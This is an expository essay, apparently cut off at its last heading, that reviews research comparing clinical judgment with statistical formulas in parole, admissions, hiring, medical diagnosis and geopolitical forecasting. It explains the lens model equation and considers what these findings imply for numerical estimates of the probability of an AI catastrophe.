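# Clinical versus statistical prediction and what it implies for numerical estimates of AI risk

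## The question Meehl asked and the inference drawn from it

Clinical versus statistical prediction is a long-running research question in psychology about how to turn information on a case into a forecast. The information might be a prisoner's record at a parole hearing, a university applicant's grades or a psychiatric patient's history. Someone can read the file and form an opinion, or put the same facts through a formula. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its lasting form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and most studies since then have found the formula at least as accurate as the expert. Those findings seem to bear on the newer problem of how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence.

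*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts the dispute Meehl was joining. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because his chances depend on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill thought that if each patient's uniqueness made a statistician's table of earlier patients useless, it would make a doctor's memory of them useless too. Meehl ended up closer to Hill. He granted that cases are unique and wanted to know when counting past cases still helps to predict new ones.

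To get an answer, Meehl narrowed the question to whether a fixed rule or an expert's informal judgment predicts better on average over many cases. Both sides get the same information, and each prediction has only a few possible outcomes, such as whether or not a parolee reoffends. He left open-ended questions to clinicians. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives a further condition from the 1954 book, that the formula must get no credit for fitting chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Researchers usually meet that condition by testing the formula on fresh cases.

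### Collecting information and combining it

The words "clinical" and "statistical" mislead, because one suggests an interview and the other a test score. Dawes and colleagues stress that the two terms refer to ways of combining information and have nothing to do with where it came from. A piece of information that serves as an input to a prediction is a *cue*. *Clinical* (or holistic) judgment means combining cues in one's head, without a fixed rule. *Mechanical combination* means combining them by a fixed rule that gives the same output whenever the inputs are the same. Cues of any origin can go into either process:

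| | Combined in the head | Combined by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Cues from a human observer** | A psychiatrist examines a patient and gives a prognosis | Raters score a patient on 30 traits, and a formula adds the weighted scores |
| **Cues from tests and records** | A dean reads an applicant's grades and test scores and predicts first-year marks | A clerk enters the same grades and scores in an equation |

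The upper right cell is the surprising one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an example, a scale that a researcher named Wittman published in 1941 to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock. Its 30 variables ranged from the duration of the psychosis, which is nearly a plain fact, to impressions such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Even with impressions among its inputs, the scale correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff, conferring before treatment began, identified 52 percent.

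Dawes and colleagues concede that it is not always clear where coding stops and integration starts. Suppose a doctor records an overall "gestalt" impression of a patient and the formula treats it as one more cue. Dawes and colleagues ask whether that impression is an input or whether the doctor has already combined the cues.

### Mechanical rules and statistical rules

A mechanical rule need not be based on statistics. Recht gives the example of a tax credit. A computer can determine who qualifies by applying hard thresholds for income and expenses, which nobody derived by counting how past cases turned out. *Statistical* (or actuarial) prediction is mechanical prediction that uses a rule derived from *outcome data*, meaning records of what happened in past cases.

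Wittman's scale belongs to the second group. Its weights came from a judgment about how often and how strongly earlier studies had stressed each trait. Outcome data were used only after the treatments ended, to score the predictions. A rule can therefore be checked against outcome data without having been fitted to them.

The research literature often groups different kinds of rules together. When Grove and Meehl compare "mechanical" prediction with clinical judgment, the mechanical side includes regression equations fitted to thousands of cases, plain unweighted sums, and single cues with cutoffs that may have been chosen arbitrarily. This is a fair way to test whether consistency beats intuition, but an overall result about mechanical prediction is, by itself, little evidence about a rule with no outcome data behind it at either stage.

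### Burgess's parole score

The earliest comparison of clinical and statistical prediction that Grove and Meehl know of followed a parole scandal. In 1926, inmates escaping from an Illinois prison murdered a deputy warden, and police searching the office found letters showing that officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that the governor appointed a commission. One of its members was Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who was not a strong statistician.

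Burgess took the records of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three institutions, and examined 21 factors, among them the type of offense, the man's age and his work record. Others now seem dated, such as the nationality of the man's father and a "social type" such as hobo or ne'er-do-well. Each man scored one point for every favorable factor. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the resulting table for 1,000 men. One of the 68 men with 16 points or more violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with four points or fewer. Between those groups, the violation rate rises at every step down the scale.

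Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men's prospects. Meehl's book reports on two of them (Grove and Meehl later wrote three), each of whom sorted prisoners into likely successes, likely failures and doubtful cases. Comparing their judgments with the score requires a cutoff for predicting success. Recht reports one pair of results for the score, and Meehl's text, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives another. Both pairs follow from the table in Schuessler, one with a cutoff of ten points and the other with a cutoff of seven.

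| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, success at 10 points or more | 86% | 51% |
| Score, success at 7 points or more | 76% | 69% |

With a cutoff of ten, the score does at least as well as both psychiatrists on both successes and failures. With a cutoff of seven, it does somewhat worse than they do on successes but clearly better on failures. The psychiatrists also had an advantage, because they could leave out doubtful cases while the score covered every man. Nobody knows how many cases they left out.

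The score was only slightly more accurate than a blanket forecast of success, though. In the table, 715 of the 1,000 men kept their parole, so the blanket forecast would have been right 71.5 percent of the time, while the score with a cutoff at seven was right 75.7 percent. That improvement is typical of parole tables. Schuessler cites a review of 22 published tables which found that they cut prediction errors by an average of 16 percent compared with the blanket forecast.

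It is also unclear what kind of rule this was. According to Grove and Meehl, expert opinion decided which factors counted as favorable. According to Schuessler, a man got a point for each subgroup he belonged to whose violation rate was below average. If so, the outcomes determined the direction of every factor, and the score was a crude statistical rule. Burgess would also have tested the score on the same men whose outcomes he had used to build it. Grove and Meehl think this overstated the score's accuracy only negligibly, because there were so many cases and Burgess did not try to find the best weights. On either account, Burgess knew how each man's parole had ended.

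### Three ways of scoring a prediction

Counting hits is a blunt method, as the shifting line in Burgess's table shows, and most of the later literature uses finer measures.

*Validity* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of Pennsylvania parolees in which interviewers' ratings had a validity of at most 0.06 for predicting what happened in the following year, while a formula using three facts from the record reached 0.22.

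*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency with which the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of 100 men a 34 percent risk of violating parole, about 34 should go on to violate it. A rule can lose calibration and still rank people tolerably well. Illinois drew up a new table modeled on Burgess's in 1938. Schuessler reports that when a researcher checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates were on average about 13 percent below those predicted, because conditions had changed since the table was made. A later researcher devised a way to update the table every year with the newest parole results.

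The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

Burgess's table shows that forecasts can be perfectly calibrated yet useless for telling one man from another. Forecasting the overall violation rate, 28.5 percent, for each of the 1,000 men has this result and gives a Brier score of 0.204. Using the rate for each man's own band of points improves the score to 0.158, though this figure is optimistic because the rates come from the same men.

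All of these measures require a fair number of outcomes. If one paroled man stays out of trouble, that doesn't show whether 34 percent was the right figure for him.

### From parole to AI catastrophe

The inference to AI goes roughly like this. Experts who weigh evidence in their heads do worse than explicit arithmetic applied to the same evidence. Someone who forms an overall impression of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is weighing evidence in their head. They could instead split the question into steps, judge the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. To use invented numbers, they might put 0.5 on the arrival of AI systems powerful enough to do the damage, 0.4 on such systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend, and 0.3 on people then failing to stop them, which gives 0.06. Since this is explicit arithmetic, the 6 percent deserves more trust than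 the impression.

Estimating parts separately and combining them by arithmetic is called *decomposition*, and the argument for it has some merit. Wittman's scale is a decent precedent, since judgment supplied both the inputs and the weights, and the total still beat the psychiatrists. But Wittman could check the scale against 343 treated patients. The task was also easier in one respect, because a total that ranks patients correctly is useful even if it is not a probability. A figure of 6 percent for a single catastrophe doesn't rank anything, so it is useful only if it is close to correct, which is a matter of calibration. Each judged step also looks a lot like the doctor's gestalt impression, because the person judging it combines many considerations mentally and enters the result as a single input.

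Meehl was wary of extending the result too far, even within psychology. In passages excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he declines to endorse a colleague's sweeping generalization and points out that all but one of the studies tested predictions of success in training or schooling, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

Much of the confusion comes from treating three comparisons as one. Meehl compared a **formula with an expert**, giving both the same cues and checking their predictions against outcomes. The AI argument needs evidence from comparing a **decomposed estimate with a whole estimate**. In that comparison, the same person may supply every number, and the only difference is whether they judge the answer directly or judge its parts and multiply them. Showing that Burgess's score predicts better than a psychiatrist would not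 show that this kind of decomposition helps, because no psychiatrist judged the score's 21 parts.

Another comparison is **number against no number**, the choice between stating "6 percent" and either saying "a serious possibility" or declining to answer, as the Illinois psychiatrists could with their doubtful cases. Numbers are useful partly because other people can check them and argue with them, which is equally true of a number based on intuition. Someone can therefore want forecasters to state a probability of AI catastrophe and still doubt that multiplying probabilities is the best way to reach it.

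## Comparisons of experts and formulas where outcomes are known

In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians and formulas. He judged that the clinicians did better in one, though Grove and Meehl later concluded that its statistics were inflated and that it should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Meehl's book alarmed many clinicians, and psychologists responded with dozens of new studies.

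A 1943 study by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin illustrates the design of these comparisons. Sarbin's equation predicted college freshmen's grades from two cues, an aptitude test and the high school record. The counselors had both cues, along with an interviewer's notes, more aptitude scores, interest and personality inventories, and an eight-page form covering things like siblings, hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then met the student in person. The counselors and the equation were about equally accurate for women, but the equation was more accurate for men. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) gives the validities for men as 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counselors.

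### The 136 studies

One study of freshmen settles little, so researchers turned to meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and pools them. The standard meta-analysis on this question is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). Grove and Meehl had described its method and main results in 1996.

To qualify, a study had to be in English, date from the 1920s or later, and concern human behavior or health. The studies covered subjects as varied as medical diagnosis, the outcome of psychiatric treatment, job training, parole violation and the bankruptcy of firms. The human judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to medical specialists. The mechanical methods varied just as much, as the previous section described.

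Grove and colleagues required clinicians and formulas to make predictions about the same people, so they dropped comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge the hard cases while the formula had to judge everyone. They kept "maybe" answers that seemed to express a middling level of confidence and scored them halfway between yes and no.

The studies also had to give the clinicians and the formula the same cues, or give one side a subset of the other's. In most of them, the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. This favors the clinicians, so it could be a reason to doubt their wins but not the formula's.

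The search found 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons, because many studies tested several judges against several formulas. Grove and colleagues took the median difference within each study as that study's result. This keeps a study with hundreds of comparisons from dominating the results and prevents anyone from comparing only the best formula with the worst clinician. However, the median describes a middling formula, while someone choosing a formula for actual use would pick the best one available.

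The studies reported accuracy in different ways, so Grove and colleagues had to transform the figures before comparing them. The standard transformation for a hit rate *p* is arcsin √*p*, and for a correlation *r* it is ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. They called a result clear if the transformed difference was at least 0.1, a threshold they admit was somewhat arbitrary. In the middle of the scale, this is the difference between 60 and 50 percent correct, or between correlations of 0.57 and 0.50. Some later summaries give the threshold as five percentage points, which doesn't match the method Grove and colleagues describe. Five points would be right near the top of the scale, where 0.1 is the gap between 90 and 95 percent, or under a common variant of the arcsine formula that doubles the result.

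In the 1996 count, 64 studies clearly favored the formula, 64 were close to a tie and 8 clearly favored the clinician. In the final paper, these counts are 63, 65 and 8. On average, the formula was about 10 percent more accurate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the advantage as small but consistent, which seems fair.

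The formula did as well as the expert or better in 94 percent of studies, and the expert did as well as the formula or better in more than half, because both figures count ties. Grove and Meehl think a tie should count for the formula because formulas are usually cheaper to run. That is a good reason to use a formula, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. The studies with a clear winner are better evidence. If the two methods were equally good, clinicians should have won about half of those 70-odd studies, but they won 8.

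Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found that the formula did substantially better than the clinician in 33 to 47 percent of studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent.

### Where the formula's lead grew or shrank

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, so that clinicians could specialize in them, but they found none. The eight exceptions came from different fields and professions. In seven of them the clinicians had more data than the formula, which probably helped. Extra data can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians also had more data in most of the other studies and usually didn't benefit from it. Grove and Meehl attribute the exceptions to a combination of extra data and chance. They acknowledge that someone who already trusts informal judgment could read the same eight studies as evidence of real expertise in a few areas. To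 support that reading, someone would have to replicate the result in one of those areas, and Grove and Meehl knew of no one who had.

Experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how clinicians fared against the formula. The formula's lead was larger when the cues included material from a clinical interview, which is the opposite of what many clinicians would expect. This result counts against the idea that meeting a person reveals what a file cannot.

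The type of formula mattered somewhat. Weighted sums with weights fitted to outcomes did best. Unweighted sums did less well, though research on equal weights suggests that the loss in accuracy is often small. Formulas that let one cue change the meaning of another had a hit rate about two percentage points higher than simple sums when one very large 1965 study of a personality test is excluded. That study accounted for almost all of their apparent advantage.

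A later meta-analysis covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. It included 92 results from 67 studies spanning 56 years of research, and statistical methods were again somewhat more accurate. In the most stringent subset, which had 48 results, they were 13 percent more accurate. The advantage was less uniform than in Grove's data and varied with what the practitioners were predicting, where the information came from, what kind of formula they were compared with, and how much information the practitioners and the formula each had.

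### Hiring and admissions

Grove's average covers so many kinds of prediction that it is a poor guide to any particular one. Kuncel and colleagues examined hiring and student admissions. They found 17 studies with 25 separate samples. In each, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome, and the formula used only information that the experts also had. They also excluded formulas whose developers had picked the cues after seeing which ones predicted the outcome.

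A formula can seem more accurate than it is if its weights fit chance patterns in a small group. In one of the samples, a formula using interviews, tests, biographical data and assessment exercises reached a validity of 0.78 for job performance, compared with 0.35 for the assessors. But the researcher tested the formula on the same 35 people used to set its weights. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The milder correction estimates how well the formula would do with ideal weights, which an employer could approach by refining the weights as data accumulate. The stricter one estimates how well the existing weights would do on the next group of applicants.

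| Outcome predicted | Samples | Experts | Formula, milder correction | Formula, stricter correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's validity of 0.44 is more than 50% higher than the experts' 0.28, and most of that gap remains under the stricter correction. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that when an employer hires three applicants in ten, having experts combine the applicants' information instead of a formula loses about a quarter of the extra acceptable hires that the selection system could have produced. These experts knew the jobs and the organizations well, and many had information that the formula didn't use.

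The stricter correction removes the formula's lead for advancement and for academic results other than grades, but it doesn't put the experts ahead on either. Before any correction, the formula had the higher validity in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 graduate students, for whom faculty ratings had a validity of 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

The training result rests on only two samples totaling 188 people. One of the job performance comparisons compares a formula from one meta-analysis with assessors' ratings from another, and Kuncel and colleagues concede that the assessors may not have had the same information as the formula. Kuncel and colleagues also lacked the data to correct for two problems that shrink validities in most hiring studies. Supervisors' ratings, which often serve as the measure of job performance, are unreliable, and employers have outcomes only for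 the people they hired. They think correcting for these problems would have widened the gap.

### The objection from study quality

Robert Holt, a psychologist who argued with Meehl about this literature for decades, objected that many of the studies were too poor to support such a sweeping verdict, and pooling them does not correct their flaws.

Grove replies that he and his colleagues excluded studies with serious flaws or inadequate descriptions, and that many of the remaining flaws, such as giving clinicians extra information, favored the clinicians. In Wittman's study of electroshock, the hospital's therapy staff judged how well each patient had done. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier forecasts influenced those judgments, which would have inflated the psychiatrists' score. Even so, the psychiatrists were much less accurate than the formula.

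Other flaws put human judgment at a disadvantage, and a newer version of Holt's objection is stronger. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews of violence and reoffending, all of which had concluded that structured assessment beats unstructured judgment. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious limitations that created a high risk of bias. Many used a legal or administrative decision in place of a recorded judgment of risk. That can be unfair to the human side, because a judge may keep someone in prison for the gravity of the crime, and it makes little sense to score that decision as a failed forecast.

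Viljoen and colleagues then did the review they thought was missing, registering their plan in advance and including only studies that compared the two methods directly. Their review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024), covers 31 studies, 169 results and 45,673 judgments of risk. These stricter methods did not reverse the earlier result, at least in this field. Total scores on risk assessment tools had significantly higher validity than unstructured judgments for violent, sexual and any offending.

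A formula can predict better than unstructured judgment and still often be wrong, however. In a summary of recent meta-analyses from Palo Alto University, an average of 41 percent of the people whom violence prediction tools classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offense, so most of the "high risk" predictions were wrong. Of those classed as low risk, an average of 91 percent did not commit a violent offense.

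The evidence from medical diagnosis is less favorable to formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies that compared a statistically derived rule with doctors' judgment of the same patients, for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. Each rule had to have been derived from a different group of patients than the one it was tested on. The review also looked separately at how many patients each method cleared of disease and how many of those patients had the disease after all, which an overall accuracy figure combines.

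In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases, and in 9 of those 36 the rule cleared more patients than the doctors did. The rule missed a larger proportion of cases in 8 comparisons. It missed a smaller proportion in the other 2, but only by clearing fewer patients.

Studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, help explain these numbers. In one study of 7,940 emergency patients, doctors using their own estimates cleared 68 percent, of whom 3.1 percent had a clot. The Wells score, a scoring rule, cleared 69 percent, of whom 3.2 percent had one. In another study, of 8,138 patients, only 1.3 percent of those cleared by a stricter rule had a clot, compared with 3.0 percent of those cleared by doctors. But the rule cleared only 24 percent of patients, while the doctors cleared 67 percent. The rule and the doctors had in effect used different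 cutoffs, like the ones for Burgess's parole score. Sanders and colleagues think this explains most of the differences they found.

Sanders and colleagues judged 87 percent of these studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. The researchers who calculated a rule's score may often have known the patient's diagnosis, which would favor the rule. In addition, 34 of the 46 comparisons involved structured data collection, in which the doctors may have recorded the same findings that the rule used. If doing so improved their judgment, the comparisons support only the claim that rules add little for a doctor who has already gone through the relevant cues systematically, which is narrower than the claim that doctors match formulas.

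### Political and world events

There are many parolees, students and patients, and each new case is usually much like earlier ones. Mellers and colleagues contrast the psychiatrist, who can draw on data from thousands of earlier patients, with an intelligence analyst forecasting how the Syrian civil war will affect neighboring countries. The analyst can look at other civil wars, but these are few and differ more than patients with the same diagnosis do.

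Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known attempt to make Meehl's comparison in political forecasting. Tetlock asked political experts for probabilities on many questions, typically whether some quantity would stay the same, go up or go down, and compared their forecasts with the outcomes. Crude rules that projected past rates or recent trends forward did at least as well as the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models did better still. Meehl's result therefore extends beyond psychology. But the rules and models needed past data, so they could be compared with the experts only where someone had recorded the same quantity over time.

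Tetlock and Mellers later worked on the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community's research arm. Its volunteers forecast hundreds of events, including naval clashes in the South China Sea and movements in European bond yields, and the group won all four years. The group had no statistical forecasts for most of the questions, so the tournament did not test experts against formulas in Meehl's sense.

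Formulas still helped at a later stage, when the group combined its volunteers' forecasts mechanically, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records. It then pushed the average away from 50 percent, for example from 70 percent to 90 percent, because forecasters who each know something different have more information between them than a plain average reflects. The size of the push depended on how much their information overlapped. It was large for a big crowd working separately and zero for teams of the most accurate forecasters, who had already shared what they knew. Mellers and colleagues warn that pushing too far can be harmful when the historical record looks deceptively calm. People supply every forecast, but the method depends on past outcomes to set the weights.

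### The hybrid forecasting competition

The same agency then funded a competition to test whether people and statistical models would forecast better together. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called SAGE and its results on 398 questions between April and November 2019. One was about the price of gasoline in Nairobi that November, and others were about elections, disease outbreaks, battle deaths and exchange rates.

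SAGE had 547 forecasters, recruited online and randomly assigned to one of three displays. One group saw charts of historical data where these existed, the second also saw a statistical model's forecast, and the third could also adjust the model. No one had to follow the model's forecast. SAGE combined the human forecasts with those of its models to produce one forecast per question per day. A separate team ran a control group of 538 people on a different platform, with neither charts nor models.

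The competition used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all possible answers. It runs from 0 to 2, and a fifty-fifty forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Both sides could submit dozens of differently tuned methods. SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065, about 10 percent lower than the control group's best, which scored 0.3398.

Most of this improvement seems to have come from how SAGE combined people's forecasts rather than from the models. Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed the result step by step. Applying SAGE's way of combining forecasts to the control group alone closed about 31 percent of the gap. Applying it to both groups' forecasts together, as SAGE's winning method did, raised this to 97 percent. Adding the models' own forecasts closed the last 3 percent. Many of SAGE's forecasters had seen a model's forecast before giving their own,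 so the models probably had some influence on the 97 percent as well. On questions where the strongest model was available, combined forecasts from people who had seen model output scored about 6 percent better than those from people who hadn't, and adding the models directly gained another 2 to 3 percent. None of these individual gains was statistically significant.

The average SAGE forecaster, who saw a model, did slightly worse than the average member of the control group. Only the more skilled forecasters seemed to benefit from the model, and those who could adjust it rarely did.

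The comparison most like Meehl's used 153 questions that the models could handle. The best model averaged two standard methods for extending a time series. It beat the average human forecast but did slightly worse than the best mechanical combination of human forecasts, partly because it made a few very inaccurate predictions, some of them from faulty data. More elaborate models, including a neural network, did worse than the simple average. The models and the people also tended to go wrong on different questions, so combining their forecasts should help. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of a question that would predict whether the models or the people would be more accurate, but found no clear pattern.

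Statistical models could have done better than this. The rules forbade tuning a model by hand for a particular question, and new data sources sometimes arrived only hours before the forecasters saw the question. Researchers with months to study Kenyan fuel prices would presumably have made more accurate forecasts. But only about 45 percent of the questions had an obvious series of past values to work from. For the rest, the team tried other approaches, including models built specifically for elections and leaders' resignations, but these either covered very few questions or were inaccurate.

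Two other hybrids that Mellers and colleagues describe had clearer results. One used people's estimates and records of earlier trials to predict whether vaccines and treatments would succeed in clinical trials, and it predicted better than the statistical model alone. The other averaged forecasts from polls, experts, models and a betting market for six US presidential elections, and it was more accurate than any of the four. In both cases there were earlier trials or elections to learn from.

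### Events without a run of past cases

Every study so far needed outcomes that were known fairly soon. Sarbin's students got their grades within a year, and the longest questions in the hybrid competition ran for eight months. Such studies can't include forecasts about events that are decades away or that happen at most once.

Governments ask experts about rare events because formulas have too little data to work with, but that doesn't show that experts predict such events well. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) points out that a statistical model needs structured data and direct examples, whereas people can draw on loosely similar experience. Benjamin and colleagues likewise call models ill-suited to rare or idiosyncratic events. But an expert on nuclear war has no more past nuclear wars to learn from than a formula has. When Mellers and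 colleagues consider whether Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the precedent they mention is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and they add that circumstances in 2023 were different.

A related argument is that experts can adapt when the world changes, while a formula keeps the same weights. Kuncel and colleagues reply that nobody has documented this advantage in hiring. What makes a good manager has changed little since the 1950s, and a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a cue that once predicted good performance starts to predict poor performance, which they say has never been observed. This reply is convincing for hiring, but it relies on decades of evidence that jobs are stable, and no such evidence exists for a situation that nobody has been in before.

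A few outcomes can't show which of two low forecasts is more accurate. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance, another gives it 6 percent, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores on the 0-to-1 version are 0.0001 and 0.0036. The lower forecast scores better, and a forecast of zero would have beaten both, whatever the real risk was. Over 20 comparable, independent cases, there would be no catastrophe about 29 percent of the time if the true chance were 6 percent each time, and about 82 percent of the time if it were 1 percent. Twenty cases without a catastrophe therefore favor the lower figure, but only by a factor of a little under three. Separating the two forecasters with any confidence would take roughly a hundred cases, with about one catastrophe expected at 1 percent and six at 6 percent.

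The standard comparison of experts with formulas does not test whether people estimate a probability better by breaking it into steps or by judging it as a whole. More cases of this kind would therefore not settle whether the forecaster who said 6 percent should have reached that figure by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

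## Mathematical explanations of why formulas win

Whether the results for parolees and students carry over to an event with no past cases depends on why formulas do well. Formulas may win because they always treat the same cues in the same way, in which case any fixed rule would have the advantage, even one that nobody fitted to outcomes. Or they may win because they reproduce how often each outcome occurred in past cases, which a rule with no past cases behind it can't do. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of both ideas.

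### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought that people view the world through a lens made of cues. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who cannot see a skyscraper's height directly and has to infer it from cues such as the number of floors. In 1964 the psychologist Ledyard Tucker expressed the idea as an equation that splits a judge's validity into parts.

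Suppose a dean predicts the first-year marks of 100 applicants from their school grades and test scores, and a researcher later obtains the actual marks. The researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One sum comes as close as possible to the marks, and the other comes as close as possible to the dean's predictions. The lens model equation is then

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √[(1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²)]

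- *r*ₐ is the dean's validity, the correlation between the predictions and the actual marks.
- *G* (matching) is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the dean weights the cues in the right proportions.
- *R*ₑ (predictability) is the correlation between the actual marks and the sum fitted to them. No weighted sum of these cues can do better on these applicants.
- *R*ₛ (consistency) is the correlation between the dean's predictions and the sum fitted to them.
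- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the dean tends to go above the fitted sum for students who also do better than their cues suggest. That would mean the dean has valid knowledge that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling pattern in the cues or a fact that the researcher never recorded.

If *G* is 0.9, *R*ₑ is 0.6, *C* is zero and the dean's consistency (*R*ₛ) is 0.7, validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. If the dean keeps the same slightly wrong weights but applies them identically every time, *R*ₛ rises to 1 and validity to 0.54. A formula with the right weights would reach 0.60, so most of the dean's shortfall comes from inconsistency. Random variation spreads out the predictions without making them follow the marks any better, which lowers the correlation.

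Perfect consistency also has a disadvantage, because the term with *C* disappears when *R*ₛ is 1. A judge who always follows a weighted sum can't use any valid knowledge that the sum cannot express. In the example, a *C* of 0.1 would add about 0.06 to the inconsistent dean's validity, which is much less than inconsistency subtracts. At a *C* of about 0.28 the two effects cancel out, and above that the dean predicts better without the rule.

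### How much inconsistency costs in practice

In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), Karelaia and Hogarth collected these components for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and in 186 of them the participants could learn over repeated trials. The 2008 journal version covers a somewhat different set of 249 tasks, so the averages below apply only to the 2007 version.

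People at work seldom get practice through feedback or learning trials, so *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) excluded studies that offered either. The remaining 31 studies covered tasks such as diagnosing heart disease and predicting bankruptcies.

| | All 259 tasks | Novices | Experts | Studies without feedback |
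|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (*r*ₐ) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Matching (*G*) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Predictability (*R*ₑ) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Consistency (*R*ₛ) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Knowledge missed by the sum (*C*) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 | not analyzed |

(The components in a column do not multiply out exactly to the validity at its top, because an average of products differs from a product of averages.)

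In the full set of tasks, matching and consistency are about equally far from perfect. Poor weights reduce validity more than inconsistency does in the studies without feedback, where raising consistency from 0.77 to 1 would increase validity by about 30 percent and raising matching from 0.63 to 1 would increase it by nearly 60 percent. Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected their averages for measurement error, which can come from unreliable test scores used as outcomes as well as from the judge. The correction raised both averages, but matching remained lower, at 0.77 compared with 0.85 for consistency.

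Anyone can make a judgment consistent by writing down a rule and following it, but improving the weights takes some knowledge of how the cues relate to the outcome.

Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated how much people would gain from perfect consistency alone, by replacing each judge with a weighted sum fitted to that judge's own answers (a "model of the judge"). Average validity rose from 0.55 to 0.64. The gain was 0.11 for novices but 0.01 for experts. Judging from the table, experts gained little because the weighted sum leaves out some of their knowledge. Perfect consistency would add about 0.09 to their validity, but with a *C* of 0.17, losing that knowledge would subtract about 0.06. The figures for experts come from just 27 tasks, so they are less reliable than those for novices.

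Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, later found much the same pattern across 52 tasks without feedback. The average gain was 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so there may be no gain for them. Kaufmann and Wittmann report a gain in 42 of the 52 tasks, but the individual figures they list show 35 gains, 11 losses and 6 differences that round to zero.

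Two of those tasks show when consistency makes little or no difference. In one, three pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically zero correlation with the patients' survival, so applying the same judgment more consistently would not have made it useful. In the other, weather forecasters predicted the next day's temperatures with a validity of 0.96, which left almost no room for improvement.

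If a net gain of about 0.03 is typical for experts, inconsistency can't explain most of the formula's larger wins. In the hiring studies that Kuncel and his colleagues pooled, formulas' validity for predicting job performance was 0.12 to 0.16 higher than experts'. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of that advantage came from better weights, which those formulas got from outcome data.

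### What counts as inconsistency

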